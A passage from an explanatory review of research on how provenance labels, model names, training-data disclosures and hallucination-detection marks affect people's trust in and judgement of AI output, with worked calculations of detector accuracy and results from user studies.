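Normal records improved judgement, and much of the gain came from the composites, where belief fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points. Invalid records worsened judgement, because people lost more confidence in honest posts than in deceptive ones. With only nine posts, the figures for defective records rest on very few examples. The incomplete row, for instance, compares one honest news picture with one composite, whose record also revealed the editing. Some of the change may also come from participants rating the same posts twice. A comparison between participants avoids that problem and confirms that the mark itself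 did harm. Belief in the honest news picture fell by 0.43 points more when its record was marked "incomplete" than when it looked normal.

The contrast also made posts with normal records seem more accurate. Participants who saw them in mixed feeds rated them 0.09 points more accurate than did participants who saw the same posts in feeds without defects. Similarly, people believe unlabelled posts more when nearby posts carry AI labels.

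Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with that of the picture. That seems right, but it is reasonable to doubt a picture with an invalid record if "invalid" usually means tampering, which depends on how often genuine files fail the check. Suppose a feed has 950 genuine images and 50 doctored ones, and the check fails for 4% of the genuine images and 40% of the doctored ones. Then 38 genuine images and 20 doctored ones fail. A failed check therefore raises the chance that an image is doctored from 5% to about 34%, which is enough to justify looking further but not disbelieving the picture. The warning becomes less informative as more genuine files fail because of expired certificates.

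More recent experiments are larger or closer to everyday news reading, but we can learn less from them about judgement. For *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (2026), Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed news previews to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Some previews had no credentials, some had only the logo, some added the picture's source, date and place, and some had a full panel with verification details and an edit history. On a seven-point scale, trust in the news outlet was 0.13 points higher with the logo than with no credentials, 0.29 points higher with the source, date and place added, and 0.50 points higher with the full panel. The logo alone did not raise trust in the American outlets. Outlets that the public trusted little to begin with, such as The Sun, gained slightly more than trusted ones.

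The experiment left out AI-generated images and did not compare honest pictures with deceptive ones, so it cannot show whether the extra trust went to pictures that deserved it. There is some reason to worry that it did not, because the panels that earned the most trust contained edit histories filled with identical placeholder text. The researchers used this text because they could not verify how the pictures had been edited. Adobe Research cites the experiment as evidence that credentials help people determine whether an image is trustworthy, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that credentials make people trust the image and its publisher more.

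A label can also raise trust in something it does not describe. Forstner, Lysova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, gave 202 people news articles with no label, a C2PA label, or an "Image Trust Score" modelled on the letter grades on food packaging. The labels were about the picture, but they raised trust in the article and had no significant effect on trust in the picture. When asked what the label meant, 44% of participants included the trustworthiness of the article among their answers. Only 2% to 6% opened the explanation, which was one click away. Every graded picture had an "A", so the study could not test whether people would respond appropriately to a bad grade.

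### The model's name and country

Few experiments give people the same answer under different model names. Researchers have more often tested how names affect AI systems that grade answers. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that false names shifted these graders' preferences by up to 50 percentage points. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that graders favoured their own model's answers slightly more when the names were hidden than when they were shown. We can't infer from either result how a person would react to seeing "ChatGPT" or "Gemini" above an answer.

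The closest evidence from human participants concerns the developer's country. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot that argued against their opinion for three rounds, on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Some participants read that the chatbot was "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and others that it was "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both groups actually debated the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

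Before the debate, people had less faith in the good intentions and integrity of the chatbot labelled Chinese, but they thought it just as capable. The label then made no detectable difference to how far they changed their minds, or to how often they conceded a point or argued back in the 1,209 messages they wrote. It therefore lowered trust without detectably lowering reliance. Ignoring the label was the right response here, since the model was identical. It would be a problem if a developer really had slanted its model, and Liu and colleagues warn that origin labels alone may offer weak protection against foreign influence.

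A more specific warning can change how persuasive a model is. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message calling the model politically biased made it less persuasive, which probably left more people believing their misconceptions.

Country labels may also matter more when people have less other information to judge by. Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, found that the credibility of flagged news depended on whether the AI fact-checker was American or Chinese. Liu and colleagues' result could differ because people can assess the arguments in a debate, whereas they have to take a flag on the fact-checker's authority. But the fact-checking experiment had only 139 responses, and the two studies differ in many other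 ways.

Whether users should care about a model's country depends on what they use the model for. An analysis from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, described the war in Ukraine differently from ChatGPT and the French model Mistral, and that its answers matched Chinese foreign policy. Knowing a model's country can therefore help users anticipate some geopolitical slant, but it would give the tenant almost no help with notice periods. A model's country can also affect privacy. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, a graduate student in China said she used DeepSeek to keep her data in the country, but trusted ChatGPT more for complaints about her university because the Chinese government would not see them. Her trust varied with the risk, and an average rating of each model would hide that variation.

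A model's name is most useful before someone asks a question, when they can still choose which model to use. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 70%, a person who puts 50 questions to each and accepts every answer will make 80 correct decisions. Putting all 100 questions to the more accurate model would give 90.

### Training data and first impressions

For chatbots, information about training data is hard to provide and harder to connect to a particular answer. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, note that language models cannot trace their outputs back to the original sources, and that major developers keep their data secret. A general caution about the data seems to have little effect on trust. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data on 508 people reading about nanoparticles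 in sunscreen. It had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information.

Unlike a disclaimer, a sample of training data gives people something to inspect. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people such a sample. Participants visited the website of "Emotion Reader AI", described as a system that had learned to recognise facial expressions from nearly 10,000 faces labelled by volunteers. No AI was actually involved. The experiment varied three factors, giving 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 combinations.

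The experiment first varied who did the labelling. One group watched a video of a crowd worker labelling faces, and another saw a labelling tool that they could not use. A third group was invited to label faces but could decline, and a fourth had to label faces to continue. In practice the last two groups had the same experience, because everyone who could decline did the task, and 96% of them thought it was compulsory.

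Next, participants saw a sample of happy and sad faces in which either all the labels were correct or half were wrong, and rated the credibility of the training data. They then saw either no results from the system, or unbiased or biased results for two Black and two white faces. The unbiased results were all correct, while the biased results were wrong only for the two Black faces. Finally, participants answered questions about three forms of trust: cognitive trust (a belief that the system is competent and reliable), affective trust (an emotional bond with it) and behavioural trust (a willingness to act on its output).

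Correct labels raised the data's credibility rating by 3.15 points on a seven-point scale. Higher credibility was associated with more trust of all three forms, and who had done the labelling made no significant difference. For cognitive trust, however, the effect depended on what people saw the system do. The table gives estimated cognitive trust out of seven.

| Results shown | Data seemed poor | Data seemed middling | Data seemed good |
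|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| Unbiased | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Biased | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

People who saw no results relied heavily on their impression of the data when judging the system. Good results narrowed the difference between the judgments of people who thought well of the data and those who didn't, and biased results almost erased it. People who thought well of the data did not excuse the system's failures on Black faces as exceptions, at least when they judged its competence.

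They weighed the evidence sensibly, even though they saw only four results. A system that is right 75% of the time would classify all four faces correctly about 32% of the time, so four correct results leave plenty of room for doubt, and the quality of the data still matters. But a system that is right 90% of the time on Black faces would get two out of two wrong only 1% of the time, so two failures can reasonably outweigh a good first impression.

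Affective and behavioural trust, however, were still higher after biased results among people who had seen good labelling. These people felt more attached to the system and were more willing to act on its output because they had a higher opinion of the data. For behavioural trust, this effect was between 1.4 and 1.8 points, depending on who had done the labelling. Chen and Sundar compare this to priming, in which an early stimulus affects the response to later ones, and warn that it could lead to overreliance. A person might conclude that the system is unreliable but still be more willing to follow it than someone who had not seen the good labelling.

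The contrast is less certain than it looks. Penn State's *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence* reports that people's emotional connection and desire to use the system did not fall after biased results, but the paper's published analysis shows only that good labelling still raised these forms of trust in the group that saw bias. Behavioural trust was measured by questionnaire rather than by what people did, and it averaged only 3.06 out of seven. The cognitive trust scale ended up with just five questions, all negatively worded, which may have made it more sensitive to visible failures. The biased system also got half the faces wrong while the unbiased one made no mistakes, so people may have reacted to the errors as much as to the unfairness.

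The method would be difficult to carry over to chatbots. A few labelled faces can represent a simple classifier's data reasonably well, but Hohensinner and colleagues cite a single collection of web text for training language models that holds up to 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). Any sample small enough to read could be chosen to make the data look better than they are. Participants could also see the classifier's mistakes for themselves, because anyone can tell when a smiling face is wrongly labelled "sad". The tenant can't tell just by looking whether the chatbot has the notice period wrong, so a favourable impression of its training data could last long after it had started giving wrong answers.

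## How is a possible hallucination detected and turned into a warning?

The software that places the orange mark has no more access to the right answer than the tenant does, so it estimates how likely a statement is to be false from indirect evidence. That evidence comes from the probabilities of the generated words, the model's stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers, or outside sources. Only outside sources can expose an error that the model makes confidently every time.

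### Word probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability before choosing. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these probabilities into a score for each word:

1. Record the logarithm of each chosen token's probability.
2. Drop punctuation and formatting.
3. Average the logarithms over the parts of each word.
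4. Calculate the word's uncertainty as 1 − exp(average log probability).

Suppose a word has three parts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Their natural logarithms average −0.30, and exp(−0.30) is 0.74, so the word's uncertainty is 0.26. Multiplying the three probabilities instead would give an uncertainty of 0.60, and long words would look doubtful just because they have more parts.

The score measures how expected a word was, which is only loosely related to truth. If the model could equally well have begun with "sixty days" or "a period of sixty days", its first word gets a low probability even though the answer is not in doubt. Conversely, every word of a common misconception may get a high probability. How closely the score tracks accuracy also varies between models. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues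 (2026) compared a whole-answer probability score with the factual accuracy of AI-written biographies. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.03 for two Gemini models. The service they used for another model, Llama 4, did not release the probabilities.

### Stated confidence

A developer without access to probabilities can ask the model to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100. The rating is also generated text and may not match how often the model is right.

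ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, such as what the fifth word of a certain Harry Potter chapter is. They used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% can expect 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

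Even a capable model may give confidence ratings that hardly vary. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had AI agents use a folder of financial documents to answer 41 questions three times each. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above. Its average rating was 98.5, but only 83% of the answers were right. Fable 5's high ratings were closer to its accuracy. Its answers rated 90 or above had an average rating of 94.5, and 95% of them were right. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so GPT-5.6-sol's overconfidence may be smaller than these figures suggest.

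### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A model that is guessing will often guess differently. Semantic entropy measures the disagreement while ignoring differences in wording:

1. Generate several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, so that "sixty days" and "60 days' notice" go together.
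3. Work out the share *p* of answers in each group.
4. Calculate −Σ *p* ln *p* over all the groups.

If the tenant's chatbot answers "sixty days" six times, "thirty days" three times and "ninety days" once, the entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 if they were all different.

Each claim in a long answer needs its own score. Bouchard and colleagues recommend a method in which software extracts the claims from the original answer, estimates how strongly each of the extra answers implies each claim, and averages those estimates to get the claim's score. With this method, generating more than five extra answers brought almost no improvement.

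A more elaborate method is to turn each claim into a question and ask the model that question repeatedly. This did worse, partly because many questions have several right answers. For example, the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor might become a question about what her profession was. The model's answer could be "comedian" one time and "writer" the next, and the disagreement would look like a sign of error even though both answers were correct.

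Comparing a model's answers to the same question cannot expose an error that the model repeats. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* limits its method to arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may give the right protein variant on one run and the wrong one on the next. The method does not cover answers that are consistently wrong, for example because the training data contained a misconception.

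Consistent errors are common, at least in small models. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by asking each factual question three times. One model answered all three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when the correct answer was football. Repeated errors like this made up 59% to 77% of hallucinations in three of the models, depending on the questions, and 16% to 30% in the fourth.

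The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Disagreement between answers scored 0.80 to 0.96 on varying errors but 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated ones. Part of that gap follows from the method, because the researchers used agreement to sort the errors into the two groups. With measures that did not reuse the sorting calculation, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but appeared in every model and dataset.

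Combining agreement with word probabilities does not remove the problem. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes hallucinations with both high probability and low semantic entropy, some of which occur even when the model can give the right answer. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of hallucinations where the model can give the right answer came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

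### Checking claims against a source

The remaining family compares an answer with evidence from outside the model. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

1. A language model splits each sentence into single claims that someone could check.
2. It words each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with a name.
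3. A search tool looks for relevant passages in a source such as Wikipedia or the web.
4. Another model reads each claim with its passages and labels it "supported" or "not supported".

Splitting an answer into claims matters because software that judges the answer as a whole can miss an isolated error surrounded by correct text, according to *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026). The paper's system copies claims word for word so that the splitting model cannot correct a mistake before it is checked. Copying word for word conflicts with the second step above, because replacing "it" with a name changes the claim's wording.

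This method could catch the baseball error, but each step can fail. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) notes that a splitter designed for biographies performed poorly on general requests, often producing claims that no source could confirm. The paper's checker uses only the five passages that seem most relevant, so it could miss an exception elsewhere in a housing statute. If the search returned another state's law, the checker might mark a wrong notice period as supported. A claim marked "not supported" may still be true, because the source may not cover the point.

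### How accurate detectors are

In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, the best agreement-based scores had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80 on single claims, depending on the model and topic. No method exceeded 0.72 on whole sentences, which often mix true and false claims.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table gives the AUROC of five of these detectors across four small open models. The last detector in the table is a classifier trained on the model's internal activity, which requires full access to the model. An automatic grader labelled each answer as hallucinated or not.

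| Evidence | Answering questions | Summarising text |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.67–0.76 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Stated confidence | 0.62–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Agreement (whether other answers contradict this one) | 0.63–0.74 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Agreement (semantic entropy) | 0.59–0.66 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Internal activity | 0.74–0.81 | 0.57–0.67 |

Most of these detectors do little better than chance on summaries. Even on answers to questions, the best detector scores a right answer as more suspicious than a wrong one about a fifth of the time. Larger models may give different results, particularly for stated confidence, which varied widely in *ConfidenceBench*.

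Marking the exact words that are wrong is harder than ranking answers. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested seven detectors on 6,461 AI outputs in which people had marked the errors. The detectors could compare each output with a source text. They were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged words that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong words that the detector flags). The best detector averaged 0.52 for words. For whole sentences, the best result was about 0.7, from GPT-5-mini with a suitable prompt.

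These figures probably understate how useful the marks are. GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 75% of the errors people had marked, though they often started or ended in a different place. When another model reviewed the errors GPT-5-mini had missed entirely, it attributed 64% of them to faulty human labelling. Some of the real errors GPT-5-mini missed were subtle, such as calling a restaurant "casual" when the source left its ambience blank.

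A detector's accuracy also depends on how closely its task resembles its training data. The detector with the best average scored 0.87 on the kind of question it had trained on and 0.37 on questions without a supplied source. Another detector was trained on a set of examples, 96% of which contained hallucinations. It scored 0.55 on summaries with nearly half their words wrong, but only 0.07 on answers with 4% of their words wrong, because it flagged far too much text.

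High accuracy can hide a detector's failures. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), the detectors classified 95% to 96% of tokens correctly, yet the best F1 score was 0.35. Only 4% of the tokens were wrong, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been 96% accurate.

### From a score to a mark

A designer has to decide which scores to mark, how much text each mark covers, and what the mark looks like. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared three displays. One coloured the whole answer on a scale from red (0) to green (1), another coloured only the parts that scored below 0.5, and the third added the score as a number. The paper acknowledges that red and green are a poor choice for colour-blind readers.

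They also tried each display on single terms and on phrases. One wrong term lowers the score of its whole phrase, so marks on phrases are easier to spot but also cover correct words. The detector can also change with the size of the unit. Villavicencio and colleagues used probabilities to score words, but the model's stated confidence to score reasoning steps and whole answers. Their word display used darker red for greater uncertainty, showed the exact figure when the reader pointed at a word, and let readers set the threshold.

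A claim's score can be good enough to rank it against other claims without being a usable probability. Bouchard and colleagues found that most claim scores were at best moderately calibrated, and the average gap between score and actual accuracy was rarely below ten percentage points. A reader who takes a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of being true may therefore be misled.

Designers can also use a low score to change the text. Do and Geyer tested replacing doubtful content with "[..]" or with something vaguer, so that "Paris in 1950" became "another country in the 1950s". Removing doubtful claims also removes some true ones. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 original claims, they removed about 23 false ones and 27 true ones.

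### What a flag is worth

Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false, and a detector flags 70% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It flags 22 claims, 14 of them false, so 64% of its flags are correct. Of the 78 unflagged claims, 6 are false. This detector would have an AUROC of about 0.80 or more, which matches or beats the best claim-level result in Bouchard and colleagues' tests.

Moving the threshold to catch more errors also produces more false alarms. The middle row of the table shows the detector just described, and the other two rows show what might happen with a stricter and a looser threshold.

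| Threshold | False claims flagged (of 20) | True claims flagged (of 80) | Flags that are right | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 80% | 12 |
| Middle | 14 | 8 | 64% | 6 |
| Loose | 18 | 24 | 43% | 2 |

A loose threshold, which flags more text, makes sense when missing an error is dangerous and checking is quick. A strict threshold is better if readers would start ignoring the warnings after too many false alarms.

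The same detector's flags become less reliable as the model improves. If a better model makes only 5 false claims in 100, the detector flags on average 3.5 false claims and 9.5 true ones, so only about 27% of its flags are right. If a share *b* of claims is false and the detector flags a share *t* of false claims and *f* of true ones, the share of flags that are right is *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*). To keep that share at 64% with the better model, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of true claims to about 2%. This could be even harder if the better model's remaining errors are mostly ones it repeats confidently.

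The best response to a flag also changes when the model improves. With the first model, a reader who rejects every flagged claim and accepts the rest makes 86 correct decisions, compared with 80 for accepting everything. With the better model, the same rule gives 89, compared with 95 for accepting everything. Discrimination is 60 points in both cases, because the reader still accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but with the better model most of the rejected claims are true. A flag is then a good reason to check the claim further but not enough reason to reject it, as with a failed provenance check.

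Readers may also draw conclusions from a missing flag, as they do from a missing AI label. Some extra trust is reasonable, because only about 8% of the first model's unflagged claims are false, compared with 20% of all its claims. But readers see no difference between the six false unflagged claims and the 72 true ones, and Huang and Lane warn that errors a detector misses may pass as reliable. If the detector relies on agreement, those six are likely to include the errors that the model repeats every time. A missing flag can also mean that the software found no claim it could check. A display could mark claims as "supported by a source", "doubtful" or "not checked", so the tenant would not mistake an unchecked notice period for a confirmed one.

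## Do marks on doubtful passages help users reject errors?

The orange mark on the tenant's section number is useful only if it changes what the tenant does with that number. Researchers have often asked people whether they like such marks and whether the marks make them trust a system more. Fewer have measured whether the marks help people reject more false claims without also rejecting more true ones, and their results conflict.

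### More trust in the same text

Do and colleagues measured opinions in two experiments. In the first, 104 IBM employees read a question about Beyoncé's films, an answer, and a source text they were told to assume was accurate. The researchers wrote the answer themselves and made about half of it wrong. Participants rated the plain answer first and then six marked versions, which applied each of the three colour displays once to single terms and once to whole phrases. The second experiment repeated this with 104 other employees and answers about medicine or human resources, in which about a third of the terms were wrong.

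In the first experiment, trust in the system averaged 2.63 on a seven-point scale for the plain answer and between 3.21 and 3.62 for the marked versions. In the second, it averaged 2.75 for the plain answer and between 2.94 and 3.67 for the marked versions. Every increase was statistically significant except the one in the second experiment for the display that put a number on each term. Participants' favourite display was the one that coloured every phrase.

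Do and colleagues describe this as calibrating trust, but the text contained the same errors with or without the marks, so people had no reason to trust the text more. However, they were asked about the AI system, and a system that points out its errors is more useful than one that doesn't, because readers can skip the red parts and keep the rest. Some extra trust in the system was therefore reasonable, and the average ratings stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

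The researchers' best evidence for calibration is that trust moved in both directions. In the first experiment, the 87 people who had rated the plain answer's accuracy low or middling trusted the system more after seeing the marks, while the 17 who had thought the answer accurate trusted it less. The second experiment showed the same pattern, with groups of 91 and 13. Calibration would produce this pattern, since everyone was judging the same flawed answer and should have ended up with similar views. But people selected for an unusually high or low first rating tend to give a more average one next time anyway, and no group rated the plain answer twice, so it is unclear how much of the change this explains.

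The marks were also accurate by design. The researchers set the scores by hand in the first experiment. In the second, they calculated them by comparing the altered answer with the correct original, which a real detector would not have. To show that users' trust was calibrated, they would have needed to vary the quality of the answer or the marks and see whether trust changed with it. Without that test, we can't rule out that randomly placed colours would have raised trust as much, through the same rule of thumb that leads people to find an answer reassuring just because it comes with an explanation.

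### Highlighting errors or hiding them

Do and Geyer measured participants' judgements as well as their trust. They asked 148 IBM employees to imagine being journalists and to read four AI-written biographies of obscure people. The average biography contained 34 facts, of which about 15 (43%) were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct, and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. Each participant saw only one of the five displays in the table.

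| Display | Statements judged correctly | Trust in the system (out of 5) | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

Only two differences in the first column of figures were statistically significant. People judged more statements correctly when the doubtful parts were removed or made vague than when they were highlighted. No display differed significantly from the plain answer, so the experiment does not show that highlighting harms accuracy or that hiding improves it. A rough calculation from the reported spread of scores gives a range for the effect of highlighting, from 27 points worse than the plain answer to 3 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

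That is surprising, because the marks were almost as accurate as possible. Human checkers, not software, had labelled each fact. Anyone who rejected the statements that matched the orange text and accepted the others would have been right nearly every time. Blue marks on the reliable parts gave the same information, but people who saw them did no better than people who saw no marks. Fewer people opened Wikipedia when doubtful parts were highlighted, perhaps because the marks felt like a substitute for checking, but this difference was not significant either.

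The results for hidden content should be read differently, because removing errors changes the answer itself. The highlighted biographies were 43% wrong, while the edited ones contained no known errors, and people correctly rated the edited answers as more accurate. Because the system's output had improved, the extra trust in the last two rows is better evidence of calibration than the rise that Do and colleagues found.

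Removal also made the task easier, because a statement's absence from the edited biography was a clue that it was false. Rejecting every missing statement works perfectly when human checkers have removed only false ones. An ordinary detector would also remove some true statements, and the same strategy would lead people to reject them.

Highlighting didn't raise trust in Do and Geyer's study, although it did in Do and colleagues' experiments. This may be because Do and colleagues' participants saw the plain answer before the marked ones and could tell what the marks added, while each of Do and Geyer's participants saw only one display. Someone using a single chatbot is more like Do and Geyer's participants.

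Do and Geyer favour hiding doubtful content in tasks like this one. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people in a cooperative conversation do not say what they believe to be false. People who break this rule lose trust, and an AI system that displays a claim while marking it as probably wrong seems to break it too. Users may then abandon the system. Hiding content also seemed to do little harm to the answers, since participants did not rate the edited versions as significantly less complete or coherent.

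This may be partly because the participants knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, as Do and Geyer acknowledge, and so could not notice when a detail they had never heard of was missing. A historian reading about a familiar figure, or a patient looking for the dose of a drug, would be more likely to notice the gap.

A more serious objection is that real detectors would hide true content too. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), only 45% to 51% of an automatic checker's flags on medical answers were for real hallucinations. Deleting everything it flagged would have removed roughly one sound claim for every false one. The system instead used the flags to trigger corrections, and 1.7% of its final answers contained a genuine error.

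Hiding doubtful text also prevents users from checking it. If the chatbot replaces "sixty days" with "a period of notice", the tenant is less likely to be misled but has no figure to compare with the statute. Readers can't tell from vague wording that something was in doubt, whereas a removed passage leaves "[..]" behind. Do and Geyer would minimise vague wording where people need precision, as in decisions about health, and they do not extend their findings to high-stakes systems that need human oversight. They suggest letting readers see the hidden text by pointing at it, which would keep some of the benefit of both approaches.

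### Marking words, steps or whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues ran an experiment with 192 Americans, most of whom had a degree and none of whom worked in medicine. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three groups saw it either for each word, for each step of the reasoning in a diagram, or as a single score for the whole answer. Everyone could follow the links in the answers or search the web.

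The table gives the paper's main-text estimates of how often participants' final answers agreed with the AI system's. Discrimination is the difference between the two columns.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
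| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |

The differences in discrimination between displays were not statistically significant, including the apparent drop for the single score. The paper's second set of estimates differs by a few points, but the single score still ranks last.

Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly either. This is the same finding in another form, because when half of the answers are right, the share of correct decisions is 50% plus half the discrimination. The first row therefore implies an accuracy of 65.5%, close to the 65.7% that Villavicencio and colleagues report. In this design, accuracy does not change if participants' agreement with right and wrong answers rises by the same amount.

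Marking doubtful words raised agreement by 5.9 points for right answers and 5.6 for wrong ones, so the marks worked much like the reassuring seal on the hundred answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks provide "local reassurance": if a few words are dark red, readers may take the rest as safe. The experiment did not test this explanation. Some participants found the marks a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise".

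The diagram of reasoning steps left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. Participants clicked a link in 32% of cases, compared with 56% without uncertainty information, and searched the web in 25% of cases instead of 34%. They also became less confident in their own answers. The remaining checks were better targeted, so the drop in checking is not clearly overreliance. People who saw the diagram searched in 34% of cases when the answer was wrong and 16% when it was right, while people who saw no uncertainty information did not search significantly more when the answer was wrong. Those who saw the diagram seem to have used it to decide when to look further, but they were no better at rejecting errors and didn't finish significantly faster.

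These results can't show which size is best, because the source of the scores and the style of display changed along with the size. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this on the grounds that each size calls for its own method in practice, which is fair if the aim is to compare realistic designs.

Do and colleagues kept the style of display the same but varied whether the marks were on terms or phrases, and their two experiments gave opposite results. People trusted the system more with marks on terms in the first experiment (3.54 against 3.25) and with marks on phrases in the second (3.53 against 3.15). The number of marks may explain this. The answer about films had 10 marked terms, while the medical answer had 17 and the human resources answer had 39. In the second experiment, people found the answer harder to check with a number on every term than with no marks. When asked directly in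 the first experiment, 53% preferred phrases and 27% preferred terms. These ratings and preferences are opinions and do not show how many errors people would have caught.

The basis for a mark may matter more than how much text it covers. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, first released in 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlights in AI-written code. Highlighting code that programmers were likely to edit led to more focused edits and greater satisfaction, although some participants wondered why the AI system pointed out its own mistakes rather than leaving them out. Do and colleagues also cite work by Agarwal and colleagues, who found no correlation between a code model's confidence and actual errors. Marks based on that confidence would not have reliably directed programmers to errors, however much code they covered.

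### Experiments in which marks helped

The clearest benefit comes from a shopping task in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). In each of three comparisons, 120 people used an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The tool was mostly right on the first two comparisons, but its first reply on the third often contained a wrong measurement. One group saw plain text. A second group saw measurements marked in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third group also saw the remaining measurements marked in green.

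On the hard comparison, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green. Both differences from plain text were significant. On the two easy comparisons, accuracy was high and similar in all three groups. The marks therefore helped people avoid errors without making them reject sound answers. But more than 40% of the people who saw marks chose the wrong car on the hard comparison, where guessing at random would give 50%.

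People did better with marks mainly because they asked the tool follow-up questions. Among those who saw marks and began by asking the tool for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second comparison, when the measurements were right, and 15 of 31 did on the third. Without marks, 2 of 19 people who began this way followed up on either comparison. Yet the three groups' ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ significantly, at 4.1 out of 5 for plain text, 3.8 for red marks and 4.0 for both colours, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the benefit.

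The experiment favoured marks in two ways. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third comparison, so asking again reliably corrected the error. They also chose errors in which the model had low confidence. A high-confidence error would have been unmarked in one display and marked green in the other, and the green could have made it more convincing.

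Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, found a smaller improvement with more realistic marks. Twelve people in Japan each read 80 AI answers about fictional companies and took a short quiz on each answer. They could open the source documents with one click. Some answers contained one or two planted errors. The language model GPT-5 compared every sentence with the documents and supplied the marks.

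| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No marks | 78.1% |
| One colour for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradictions and unsupported claims | 87.5% |
| Separate colours with written explanations | 86.9% |

All three marked displays did significantly better than no marks, but the differences among them were not clear. Participants still ranked the more informative displays as more useful, with explanations highest. They also opened the documents less often with explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers compared with 12 with only the two colours. The evidence for that difference is weak, but it resembles the result for the diagram of reasoning steps, where a fuller display was also associated with less outside checking.

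The quiz scores only indirectly measure how well participants could tell the AI system's correct claims from its errors, because participants answered questions about the documents and did not accept or reject the claims themselves. Twelve people are also too few to show how much the benefit varies from person to person.

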